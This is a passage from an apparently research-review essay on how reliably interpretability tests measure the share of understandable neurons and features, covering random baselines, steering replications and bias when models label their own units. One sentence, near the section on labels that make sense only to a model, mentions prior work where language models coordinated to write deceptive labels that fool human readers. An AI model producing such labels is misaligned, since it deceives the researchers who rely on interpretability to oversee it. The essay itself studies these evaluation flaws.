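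The hardest choice to standardise is what counts as a single concept. *Zoom In* used InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron as an example of polysemanticity. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars. On that reading, the neuron would count as interpretable. But a V shape would not by itself explain the whiskers and furry legs in the images that *Feature Visualization* generated for this neuron, so the new reading needs more evidence than a shared shape. The formula for the share would still allow a researcher to adopt it.

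### The same test on an untrained network

A high share is informative only if a network with nothing to find would get a lower one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

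- the normal trained model
- a fully randomised model, with Gaussian random numbers in place of every weight matrix, including the embeddings, drawn to match the original matrix's mean and variance
- a partly randomised model, which kept the trained embeddings and the trained matrix that scores output tokens
- the model as it stood before its first step of training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurred

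Each autoencoder had 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream and was trained on 100 million tokens of text. In each autoencoder, 32 features were active on each token. The researchers sampled 100 features per autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them, mainly by fuzzing, in which a scorer judges whether marked tokens fit a label.

In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the randomised ones overlapped, and only the control stayed near 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Detection scores and standard measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input followed a similar pattern. The findings held on Pythia-160M when the researchers changed the size of the autoencoder or the number of active features, and a subset of experiments with a billion training tokens gave similar results.

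In Pythia-70M, the randomised versions scored clearly lower than the trained one. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and scores rose with model size in every version except the control. A higher average score in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that its training produced clearer concepts, since models with random weights show the same trend.

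A random network can have interpretable features because its input is still real text. In every version except the control, a given token always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so the word "Paris" leaves a recognisable trace in the activations. An autoencoder can assign a feature to that trace, and the label "the word Paris" would be correct and score well.

Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this. Suppose the incoming activations are $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are feature directions, $z$ lists the strengths of the features, most of them near zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A layer of random weights $W$ turns this into

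$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The strengths $z$ are unchanged, but the directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of those of $D$. If the text already had a sparse structure, the output has it too. Their experiments with artificial data suggest that random networks can also add sparsity. After a pass through a random two-layer network, data built from sparse features needed only slightly fewer active autoencoder features than pure Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

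A different measure did separate trained models from random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation was spread over distinct tokens in its top examples. If $q_t$ is the fraction of the total that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

written here in bits. A feature that responds only to "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models it tended to be low and did not rise in this way. The two kinds of network thus had quite different features, but the fuzzing scores could not show it, because a correct label for a single word earns as much as a correct label for sarcasm.

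Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. The control had the highest entropy because its features responded to noise and so were spread over unrelated tokens.

These results undermine the common inference that an autoencoder with a high average score has found concepts the model learned. Heap and colleagues say the results don't show that the labels are wrong, or that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They point to earlier work on chess, where autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or tied to one input symbol, so there is less structure in the input for a random network to pass on.

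If 85% of features pass in a trained model and 80% pass in a random one, more than 5% of the trained features may still reflect learning, because the trained features that pass may be entirely different from the random ones. The comparison shows that the test can't tell the two apart, so a better test is needed. The evidence also comes from one family of models and one labeller, and it covers only autoencoder features, so we can't infer from it how the neurons of a random network would score.

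### Repeating Anthropic's work on an open model

The share of units counted as interpretable can also depend on whether a unit has to affect the model's output. Anthropic's automated labels for features came from the inputs that activate them. In January 2026, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt applied a stricter standard in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, where a feature is interpretable if it reliably activates when a concept is in the input and if changing the feature also changes that concept in the output.

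Because they had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internals, one group of researchers tried to reproduce Anthropic's main findings on Llama 3.1 8B, using publicly available autoencoders. This approach assumes that models with similar tasks, data and architecture develop similar features. The findings included steering, in which researchers hold a feature at a chosen level while the model writes. For example, when Templeton and colleagues held Sonnet's transit infrastructure feature at five times its maximum, the model's advice on reaching a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge.

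Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results, extracting features with recognisable meanings and using them to steer Llama. But the steering was fragile, and whether it worked depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Some features activated in unusual ways, and similar ones were hard to tell apart, as with the five coffee features. Ronge and colleagues concluded that the method produces compelling demonstrations in selected cases but is often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

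This test covered selected features, so it gives no new estimate of the share. Some of the fragility may also be specific to Llama or to the autoencoders tested. Still, the stricter standard could change a reported share a great deal. In Liu and colleagues' study, 71% of the well-described features responded to one concept and promoted another. Those features could all pass a test on inputs alone, but they would fail if they had to respond to and promote the same concept.

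### Neurons, from 1.7% to about 90%

The largest change in a published share concerns neurons, which many researchers had given up on as units of analysis by 2023. In October 2026, three years after OpenAI's 1.7%, Cammarata gave preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Judgement | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
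| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3 and others with up to trillions of parameters.

The table counts poles (one side of a neuron's activation) rather than whole neurons. This makes sense if the two sides do separate work, but it affects the percentage. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent of each other, then both poles have one main job in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. The figure would be lower still if both poles had to do the *same* job for a neuron to count as monosemantic.

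The headline number also depends on how strictly the categories are applied. Adding the poles with two related jobs brings the total to about 97%. Cammarata gives the same figure for a slightly different measure, the proportion of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures. That figure is based on strong activations in small samples that were studied more closely. A strict grader could count an offshoot as a second meaning, which would push the share below 90% by an unknown amount. Closely related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two.

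Cammarata warns in the essay that the share of interpretable neurons varies with the threshold for weak activations and with the depth of the layer, and doesn't think a single score matters much. Early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point when the essay had no number, so it went back in as a rough indication. The 90% figure is best read as a claim that most neurons are far from arbitrary, which is weaker than claiming that nine in ten have exactly one meaning.

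### How well descriptions predict a neuron

The companion study, which Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues published in November 2026, relies less on judgements of what counts as one job. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described the neurons in writing. The researchers then gave each description to a judge model and measured what the judge could do with it.

In the detection test, the judge predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. That figure is the share of predictions that were correct, not the share of neurons that are interpretable. Many descriptions could be nearly perfect and some poor.

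Random text is also the easiest comparison, as the "famous bridges" label showed. Even against random text, an accuracy of 95% doesn't show how many flagged passages actually activate the neuron, because it doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and 4,995 that don't, so only about one flagged passage in 50 would activate it. If the judge's errors were all misses, every flagged passage would.

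Simulation is more demanding. The judge read the description and predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers measured how far those predictions could stand in for the real neuron:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{damage that the predicted activations repair}}{\text{damage that could be repaired at best}}$$

In the result, 73% of the repairable damage was recovered, where damage is the harm to the model from switching the neuron off. The share of all the damage repaired can be smaller, because some of it may not be repairable. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and 0.008 of that was repairable, a 73% recovery would undo about 0.0058, or 58% of the total.

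The 73% recovery is stronger evidence than the detection score, because a description that only identifies the right topic would not be enough to predict activations on individual tokens. However, it applies to strong activations, so it doesn't show that the description fits the whole neuron. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, and the descriptions are also most precise there.

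The researchers also used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that can do this must have captured something that drives the neuron, but it could still be incomplete. For a neuron like InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit, a description that mentioned only cats might produce a record activation and omit that the neuron also responds to cars.

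Comparing neurons with arbitrary directions in the same layer tests whether a neuron's own axis is special. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of neurons' modes, the groups of contexts in which a neuron plays the same role. Such baselines matter because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as those for neurons. The 95% and 73% would need the same control. If agents could describe random directions equally well, the scores would reflect the agents' skill and the structure of the text, and there would be no reason to prefer neurons. A random network is a separate control, which tests whether training made the neuron's axis special.

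Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which a short description can capture. They don't conclude that every neuron has only one meaning.

In related work outside Goodfire, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used this to trace circuits made of neurons. This finding removes one reason for preferring autoencoders. But sparsity concerns how few units are needed, and a small set of units can still be hard to describe.

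### Models, tools and definitions

Almost everything changed between the 2023 figure and the 2026 ones, which makes it hard to say why they differ.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, October 2026 | Tigges and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Labeller | GPT-4 | Not given with the figures | AI agents |
| Scorer | GPT-4 | Not given with the figures | A judge model |
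| What the result measures | Neurons with a good enough label | Poles with one main job | Predictions from descriptions |
| Result | 1.7% | about 90% | 95% detection, 73% recovery |

Only the 2023 figure comes with the names of both the labelling model and the scoring model. Cammarata presents the 90% as an estimate from preliminary audits, but doesn't say there which people or models sorted the poles. Tigges and colleagues mention agents and a judge model in their summary of results, but don't name the models used for either there. The missing names matter for interpreting the numbers because a labeller or scorer from the Qwen family would be closely related to the subject model.

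In InceptionV1, an improved architecture raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. This is the best evidence that models themselves have become easier to interpret. New tools can't explain the whole difference, because Cammarata also retrained the original architecture recently and its deep layers were messy again.

No experiment compares GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B under the same conditions. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference between them, since OpenAI's scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. The scores may have fallen because the tools of 2023 worked less well on the subtler neurons of larger models, but the result still doesn't support the idea that larger models are naturally easier to interpret.

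Better tools must account for some of the increase. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote most labels from a fixed set of passages, whereas agents in 2026 could run experiments. Correcting mistakes like the one about the Titanic neuron and "boat" also shows that activations that seemed unrelated are related.

The definition also became easier to satisfy. In OpenAI's main test, a label had to predict the pattern of activations over individual tokens. In Cammarata's audit, a pole has to have one main job. A unit can easily pass the audit and fail OpenAI's test, much as Paulo and colleagues' label about URLs scored well on fuzzing and badly on simulation.

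Two more measurements would largely separate these causes. Running the 2023 procedure on Qwen3-32B would show how the newer model scores by the old standard, and running the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL would show how much the new tools and definition raise the older model's score. If GPT-2 XL also scored near 90%, the models would explain little of the increase. The same agents could then grade one set of neurons by both standards to separate the effect of the tools from that of the definition.

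### Objections to the neuron results

The first reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* relays several from *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Potts's criticism is partly fair when applied to the 90% figure, which came without a full account of the audit. Measurements in the November study answer part of his criticism, but they cover only one model.

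Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models is understood, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. His figure doesn't strictly contradict the 90%, because the two are percentages of different things. A person could know what most neurons respond to and still not know how they combine to produce an answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

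Even a small share of poorly understood neurons can be a large number. To stay within inneratom-ai's 2.9% limit on added loss, the smallest Qwen3 model tested has to keep 31,000 neurons on each token, and the one with 14 billion parameters has to keep 187,000. If 3% of these were not understood, in line with Cammarata's estimate, that would be roughly 900 neurons per token in the smallest model and 5,600 in the larger one.

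The same post questions how sparse Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%, but did not prune a shared expert that runs on every token. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. With all the neurons in a single ranking, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit. The model is still sparse by either figure, so this corrects the size of the result more than it refutes it.

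The neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also look cleaner than they are. A router decides which tokens each expert receives, so an expert's neurons only process text that has already been partly sorted. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting. This finding may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata also reports roughly similar results for models without experts. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on Goodfire's model, but plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

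The choice of texts is another concern. testingthewaters asked which documents Goodfire had used, and also wanted results for system prompts and for "glitch" tokens, which can make a model behave strangely. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. If a neuron labelled "Colorado" is active on a passage about Colorado, the label could pass every detection test and still add nothing to what a reader learns from the passage. The label becomes useful when the neuron is active for no obvious reason in the prompt, but a test against random text includes few such cases.

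## How self-labelling can inflate the interpretable share

An interpretability test overstates the share of interpretable units when it passes units that have no clear meaning, and understates it when it fails units that do. There are several reasons to expect more wrong passes when the model being studied, or a closely related one, writes or grades the labels.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest form of self-labelling, the subject model labels its own units from the text that activates them. Templeton and colleagues did this to check which concepts had a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They ran Sonnet on a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on the last token, and asked Sonnet to label them. A person then judged whether each label specifically named the concept. They gave Sonnet the same kind of evidence any other labeller would get, so it had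 no special information about itself.

Researchers can also insert an activation vector directly into the model's computation and ask the model what the vector means. The model then doesn't need the text that produced the activation.

If a subject model both wrote and scored the labels for its own units, no outside model would check the result at any stage. Researchers already routinely use one model to write and score labels for a different model's units. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the standard score in SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. For this score, a single judge model writes the label and then predicts which new passages activate the feature. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which compares autoencoders with a related kind of network, used Llama 3.1 70B for both jobs.

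A model from the same family as the one being studied can write labels, rate activations or predict them. Claude 3 Opus rated the activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It also wrote labels for 100 random features and 100 random neurons in Sonnet and predicted their activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. If Opus were generally biased in Sonnet's favour, both averages would have been higher as a result, so the comparison between features and neurons is safer than either average alone.

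### Putting an activation into words

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, start from the fact that a language model can repeat or summarise a passage in its prompt. Their method replaces the passage with an activation:

1. Run the model on some text and save the activation vector $h$ at one token and one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder and a request to summarise the message in its place.
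3. Run the same model on this prompt and, at an early layer, overwrite the placeholder's vector with $h$.
4. Let the model write its answer, repeating the replacement for every token it generates.

The method needs no training. In a test on text-based games, the researchers took the activation at the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between two possible states of that object. Guessing would be right about half the time. The model chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a simple classifier trained on 100 examples.

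*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version. A source model processes a prompt, and the researcher saves one of its vectors, transforming it if necessary. A target model then processes a different prompt up to a chosen layer, where the researcher replaces one token's vector with the saved one and lets the computation continue. The two models can be the same, as in SelfIE, or different. The second prompt determines what is tested. For example, putting a country's vector in place of X in "The capital of X is" tests whether the target model can get the capital from that vector. Reading the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

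Both methods run many layers of a language model after the replacement, and those layers can add information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore warn that a correct description doesn't guarantee that the vector contained all of it. Chen and colleagues noticed that the model often continues past what the vector supports, so they gave each word $w$ of the answer a relevancy score:

$$\text{relevancy}(w) = P(w \mid \text{vector inserted}) - P(w \mid \text{vector not inserted})$$

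Both probabilities take the earlier words of the answer as given. If the model has already written "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", it will very probably write "attraction" next with or without the vector, so "attraction" scores close to zero. The vector may contain nothing beyond Mount Everest.

### The argument for inflation

The argument that self-labelling inflates the share has five premises:

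1. A labeller and a scorer with the same training make the same mistakes, so the scorer accepts wrong labels that another model would reject.
2. A fluent model can find a theme in almost any set of passages, even if the unit has no consistent meaning.
3. Where the evidence runs out, the model fills the gap from its own knowledge.
4. A model favours labels in its own wording.
5. A label can make sense to the model without making sense to people.

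If these are true, too many units without a clear meaning will pass. Let $p$ be the true share of interpretable units, $t$ the fraction of them that pass, and $f$ the fraction of all other units that pass. Then

$$\text{measured share} = pt + (1-p)f$$

Suppose 60% of features are interpretable ($p = 0.6$) and the labelling process counts 90% of those as interpretable ($t = 0.9$). If it also wrongly counts 10% of the uninterpretable features ($f = 0.1$), the measured share is 0.54 + 0.04 = 58%, slightly below the true 60%. If self-labelling raises $f$ to 0.4, the measured share becomes 0.54 + 0.16 = 70%.

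Self-labelling can also understate the interpretable share, because a weak labeller may fail to find the right words for units that have a clear meaning. With $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.1$, the measured share is only 40%. A small model labelling its own units could easily have this problem.

| $t$ | $f$ | Measured share if $p = 0.1$ | if $p = 0.6$ | if $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% | 58% | 82% |
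| 0.9 | 0.4 | 45% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 15% | 40% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 42% | 52% | 58% |

Leniency inflates the interpretable share most when few units are interpretable, because more units can then wrongly pass. For a true share of 60% to appear as 90%, at least three quarters of the uninterpretable units would have to pass, even if every interpretable one did. Moderate leniency therefore could not produce Cammarata's figure of about 90% from a much lower true share, as long as the definition of "interpretable" stayed fixed.

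### Shared mistakes

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they had neither in common.

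When researchers used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

Using an outside judge helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and judges that choose among fixed options instead of generating text. Checking for contradictions doesn't solve the problem either, since *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that models can share an error that is internally consistent.

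The effect of a mistake shared by labeller and scorer depends on the test. In detection, fuzzing and simulation, the unit's recorded activations determine the right answers. A scorer that shares the mistake behind the "famous bridges" label will wrongly predict activity on a passage about Tower Bridge, and will lose points if the test includes one. In a rating test, the scorer judges how well a passage fits a label, and there is no recorded answer to check that judgement against, so the shared mistake affects the result. The case that self-labelling inflates scores is therefore much stronger for ratings, such as those Opus gave to Sonnet's features, than for predictions.

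### Themes in meaningless units

People also see patterns that aren't there, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators sometimes did in random sentences. It matters how often automated tests pass units that have no pattern.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives rough values for $t$ and $f$. The team built a tool that helps experts diagnose bad labels and tried it on 16,384 autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each labelled every feature, and Llama scored all the labels. The team then checked several ways of sorting the features against reference judgements for 233 of them. A procedure that used only automatic measures passed 84% ($t$) of the features judged well explained in the reference set. It also passed 58% ($f$) of those judged noisy, meaning that the examples that activated them had no coherent pattern. If the true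 share $p$ were 60%, these rates would give a measured share of 74%.

Three experts using the tool made the opposite trade-off, correctly identifying 67% to 87% of the noisy features but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones. These figures include features that a classifier sorted by extending the experts' decisions.

The 58% is not a general estimate of $f$. The 233 features were unusually hard cases, and one of the researchers settled the reference judgements after reading Claude Opus 4.8's reasons for its own. The team had also chosen a pass mark that split the features roughly in half, and a stricter one would have lowered both rates. But Gemma neither labelled nor scored its own features, so $f$ can evidently be high without self-labelling. (Gemini does come from the same company.)

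A theme suggested by a model can also sway a person. For one of the features, an expert found no concept in the examples, but then adopted a theme from the labels, "careful examination of records". The expert rejected it only after rechecking the examples and finding several that didn't fit.

A test can also have flaws that let a meaningless label pass. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Passages that activated a feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, while those that didn't had 3.6. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-activating passages, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage) of 96.9%. The language models that read the labels scored 83.8%.

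The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen removed the difference and reran the test with Llama 3.1 70B, the model's score barely changed. The flaw shows that a high score on these tests need not depend on the label, but it does not show that $f$ has been raised in practice.

### Answers from the labeller's own knowledge

A description of an activation can draw on the text that produced it, on what the subject model knows about that text, or on what the labeller knows. Only a description that draws on the subject model's knowledge would let us learn something about its internals that we couldn't get from the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these sources. They tested Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the labeller to answer questions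 about activations and gives it the vectors for every token.

The researchers began with six kinds of fact from earlier studies, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The subject model and the labeller started as the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. For comparison, the researchers gave the model the original text and the question, without any activations.

| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
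|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Text alone | 64% | 68% |

Text alone matched LIT on Llama and beat it on Ministral. It did far better than Patchscopes, even though Patchscopes produced an answer for every layer of the labeller and the researchers accepted the result if any of these was right. LIT did have a statistically significant lead on some kinds of fact, such as athletes' playing positions. The comparison shows that a high score on these questions doesn't require the activations, though it doesn't prove that the labeller ignored them.

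The labeller could also have recovered the input text from the activations. To check, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations of one layer, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. With activations from every token, Llama's average accuracy was again 64%. With a single token's activation, the reconstruction was poorer, and Llama matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

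The most revealing experiments gave the subject model and the labeller different knowledge. The researchers invented people, wrote biographies and interviews about them, and trained only the subject model on these texts. In one version, each person's details were typical for someone with that name. In another, the researchers shuffled the details among the people. The last version used fantasy people with made-up details. The table shows the results with Llama for country of origin.

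| Details | Text alone | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT scored 72% mostly because the labeller guessed the country from the name. This became clear when the labeller received activations from a model trained on shuffled details, and its answers fitted the typical details better than the ones that model had learned. On the fantasy people, both methods scored zero for all six kinds of detail, although the subject model had learned them.

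Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled details for favourite sport (24%) and board game (27%). Li and colleagues attribute this to luck, since both questions have few likely answers and the method had many attempts.

They then reversed the mismatch, training the labeller on fantasy people and using a subject model that knew nothing about them. A labeller that reported only the subject model's knowledge would have scored zero. Patchscopes gave the correct detail 24% to 50% of the time, and LIT 12% to 45%. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each kind of detail had at most ten possible answers, but even those guesses came from the labeller's own knowledge.

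This strongly supports the premise that a labeller fills gaps from its own knowledge. In self-labelling, the subject and labeller are the same model and have the same knowledge, so an answer drawn from the labeller's general knowledge looks identical to one read from the activation. Researchers can tell the two apart only when the subject and labeller are different models whose knowledge differs.

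It is hard to substitute an outside labeller when the input is an activation. Li and colleagues also had Ministral describe Llama's activations, with extra training to connect the two models. Its accuracy was at most 20% on each of the six kinds of fact.

The main experiments used question-answering tasks and models with about 8 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. They also used activations from particular texts, whereas an autoencoder feature is a direction with no single source text to reconstruct.

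*Self-explaining SAE features*, a research post on using SelfIE for such directions, shows that gap-filling can happen there too. The post describes asking Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X", with a feature's direction put in place of X. A direction has no natural strength, so the method requires choosing a scale. If the scale was too small, the model gave contradictory meanings, and if it was too large, the model gave vague phrases that would fit almost anything. For one feature that was active on words beginning with "Char", some of the model's answers were about gifts or charming things, which are meanings of particular words ("charity" and "charming") rather than what the feature responds to.

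The authors compared these descriptions with ordinary labels written by GPT-3.5 and checked 100 disagreements by hand. When they judged the self-descriptions leniently, only the self-description was right in 33 cases and only the ordinary label in 9. With a stricter standard, the numbers were 20 and 21, so the advantage of self-labelling disappeared. The number of ordinary labels they counted as correct also rose from 44 to 60, although the stricter standard was for the self-descriptions, so the human judgements were evidently not very stable either.

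### Judges that favour their own output

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured a quantity much like $f$. They had 12 models answer prompts and then judge one another's answers against yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as "no commas". For each judge, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{rate of wrongly passing its own answers}}{\text{rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' answers}}$$

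where each rate covers only the criteria that the answers had failed. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were statistically distinguishable from it. On programming tasks most were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5's verdicts on those tasks were 97% accurate overall, so 20 is probably a large multiple of a very small rate. The researchers found similar favouritism towards models from the judge's own family.

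A large relative increase in wrong passes can have a small effect on the measured interpretable share. If self-preference made wrong passes 50% more common, raising $f$ from 0.1 to 0.15, the measured share in the earlier example would rise only from 58% to 60%.

Some apparent self-preference has other causes. A model that can't answer a question is also likely to misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by comparing a judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for about 90% of the total preference measured. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are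 better. Harmful bias persisted mainly where the judge was bad at the task. This suggests that self-labelling is riskiest for units the model has trouble understanding, so their labels most need an independent check.

Judges can also be biased against their own answers. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to correct biased judges, reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, where negative values mean that a model rated its own answers lower than other judges did. On a medical benchmark, Pombal and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to wrongly pass its own answers than those of unrelated models.

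None of these studies tested labels for units. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using Llama as both labeller and scorer may introduce self-preference. They expect their tests to reduce it because the model has to classify rather than give opinions about quality, but they did not measure this. Pombal and colleagues show that the bias persists even with objective yes-or-no criteria. But their judges were deciding whether an answer was good, and a preference for a label's wording would not by itself make a scorer's predictions of activity more accurate. Self-preference, like shared mistakes, is a greater risk when the scorer rates the label directly.

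### Labels that make sense only to a model

If the labeller and scorer interpreted a label's words differently from people, the label could help the scorer predict activations but mislead human readers, who would predict them less accurately. Kim, Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels, so such a mismatch is possible in principle.

In most checks, models' scores have agreed well with human judgement. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce feature splitting and absorption, used GPT-5-mini as the scorer and found that its judgements matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. GPT-5's scores also agreed well with GPT-5-mini's. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), people and GPT-4o rated the interpretability of 100 features, and their ratings differed by less than two points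 for most features.

The 97.3% agreement may be less impressive than it looks. If it and the correlation of 0.74 describe the same yes-or-no judgements, one answer must have made up only about 5% or 6% of them. A scorer that always gave the common answer would then have matched people about 94% of the time. Neither study tested a model on its own features, so the results make a general gap between models and people less likely but provide little evidence about self-labelling.

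### An effect of unknown size

No published study appears to have directly measured how much self-labelling inflates the interpretable share. Self-labelling may raise the share in some models and lower it in others.

In an experiment by van der Ben and colleagues, Gemini Flash scored both its own labels and those of GPT-4o-mini, and the average detection scores were similar. This is mild evidence that Gemini Flash does not strongly favour its own labels in detection. But the two labellers may differ in skill, which could hide a preference, and neither was the subject model, so the experiment did not test a model labelling its own features.

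Comparing the shares from an outside labeller and a self-labeller is not enough to measure inflation. Suppose again that 60% of units are interpretable, and that with the outside labeller $t = 0.8$ of these pass the test, along with $f = 0.1$ of the other units, for a measured share of 52%. If the subject model writes better labels for its interpretable units, $t$ might rise to 0.9 and the share to 58%. If its labels are no better but the test becomes more lenient, $f$ might rise to 0.25, which also gives 58%. The first increase is a real improvement and the second is pure inflation, but the measured shares are identical.

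## Whether a model understands its own features better than an outsider does

A subject model has one clear advantage over other labellers because it already uses the features it labels. An outside labeller has to infer what a feature represents from a few passages. The subject model's later layers process the feature's direction every time the feature is active, and the model might be able to put some of that processing into words. Self-labelling could also take less work, because nobody would have to collect top activations for each new feature.

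### The privileged access hypothesis

Researchers wanted programs to explain themselves long before language models existed. Barez and colleagues mention MYCIN, a 1970s medical expert system that could show the rules behind its decisions. A language model has no such list of rules. The privileged access hypothesis holds that a suitably prompted or trained model can still describe internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour, and that this gives it an advantage in interpreting itself.

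Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested a comparative version of the claim, that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. This version is easier to test, but it is a different claim. In their main experiment, every labeller receives the feature's direction, so the other models have more to work from than the subject model's inputs and outputs. If the subject model labelled features more accurately, that would show that it interprets the direction better, but not that it has information the others lack.

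### Five labellers for the same features

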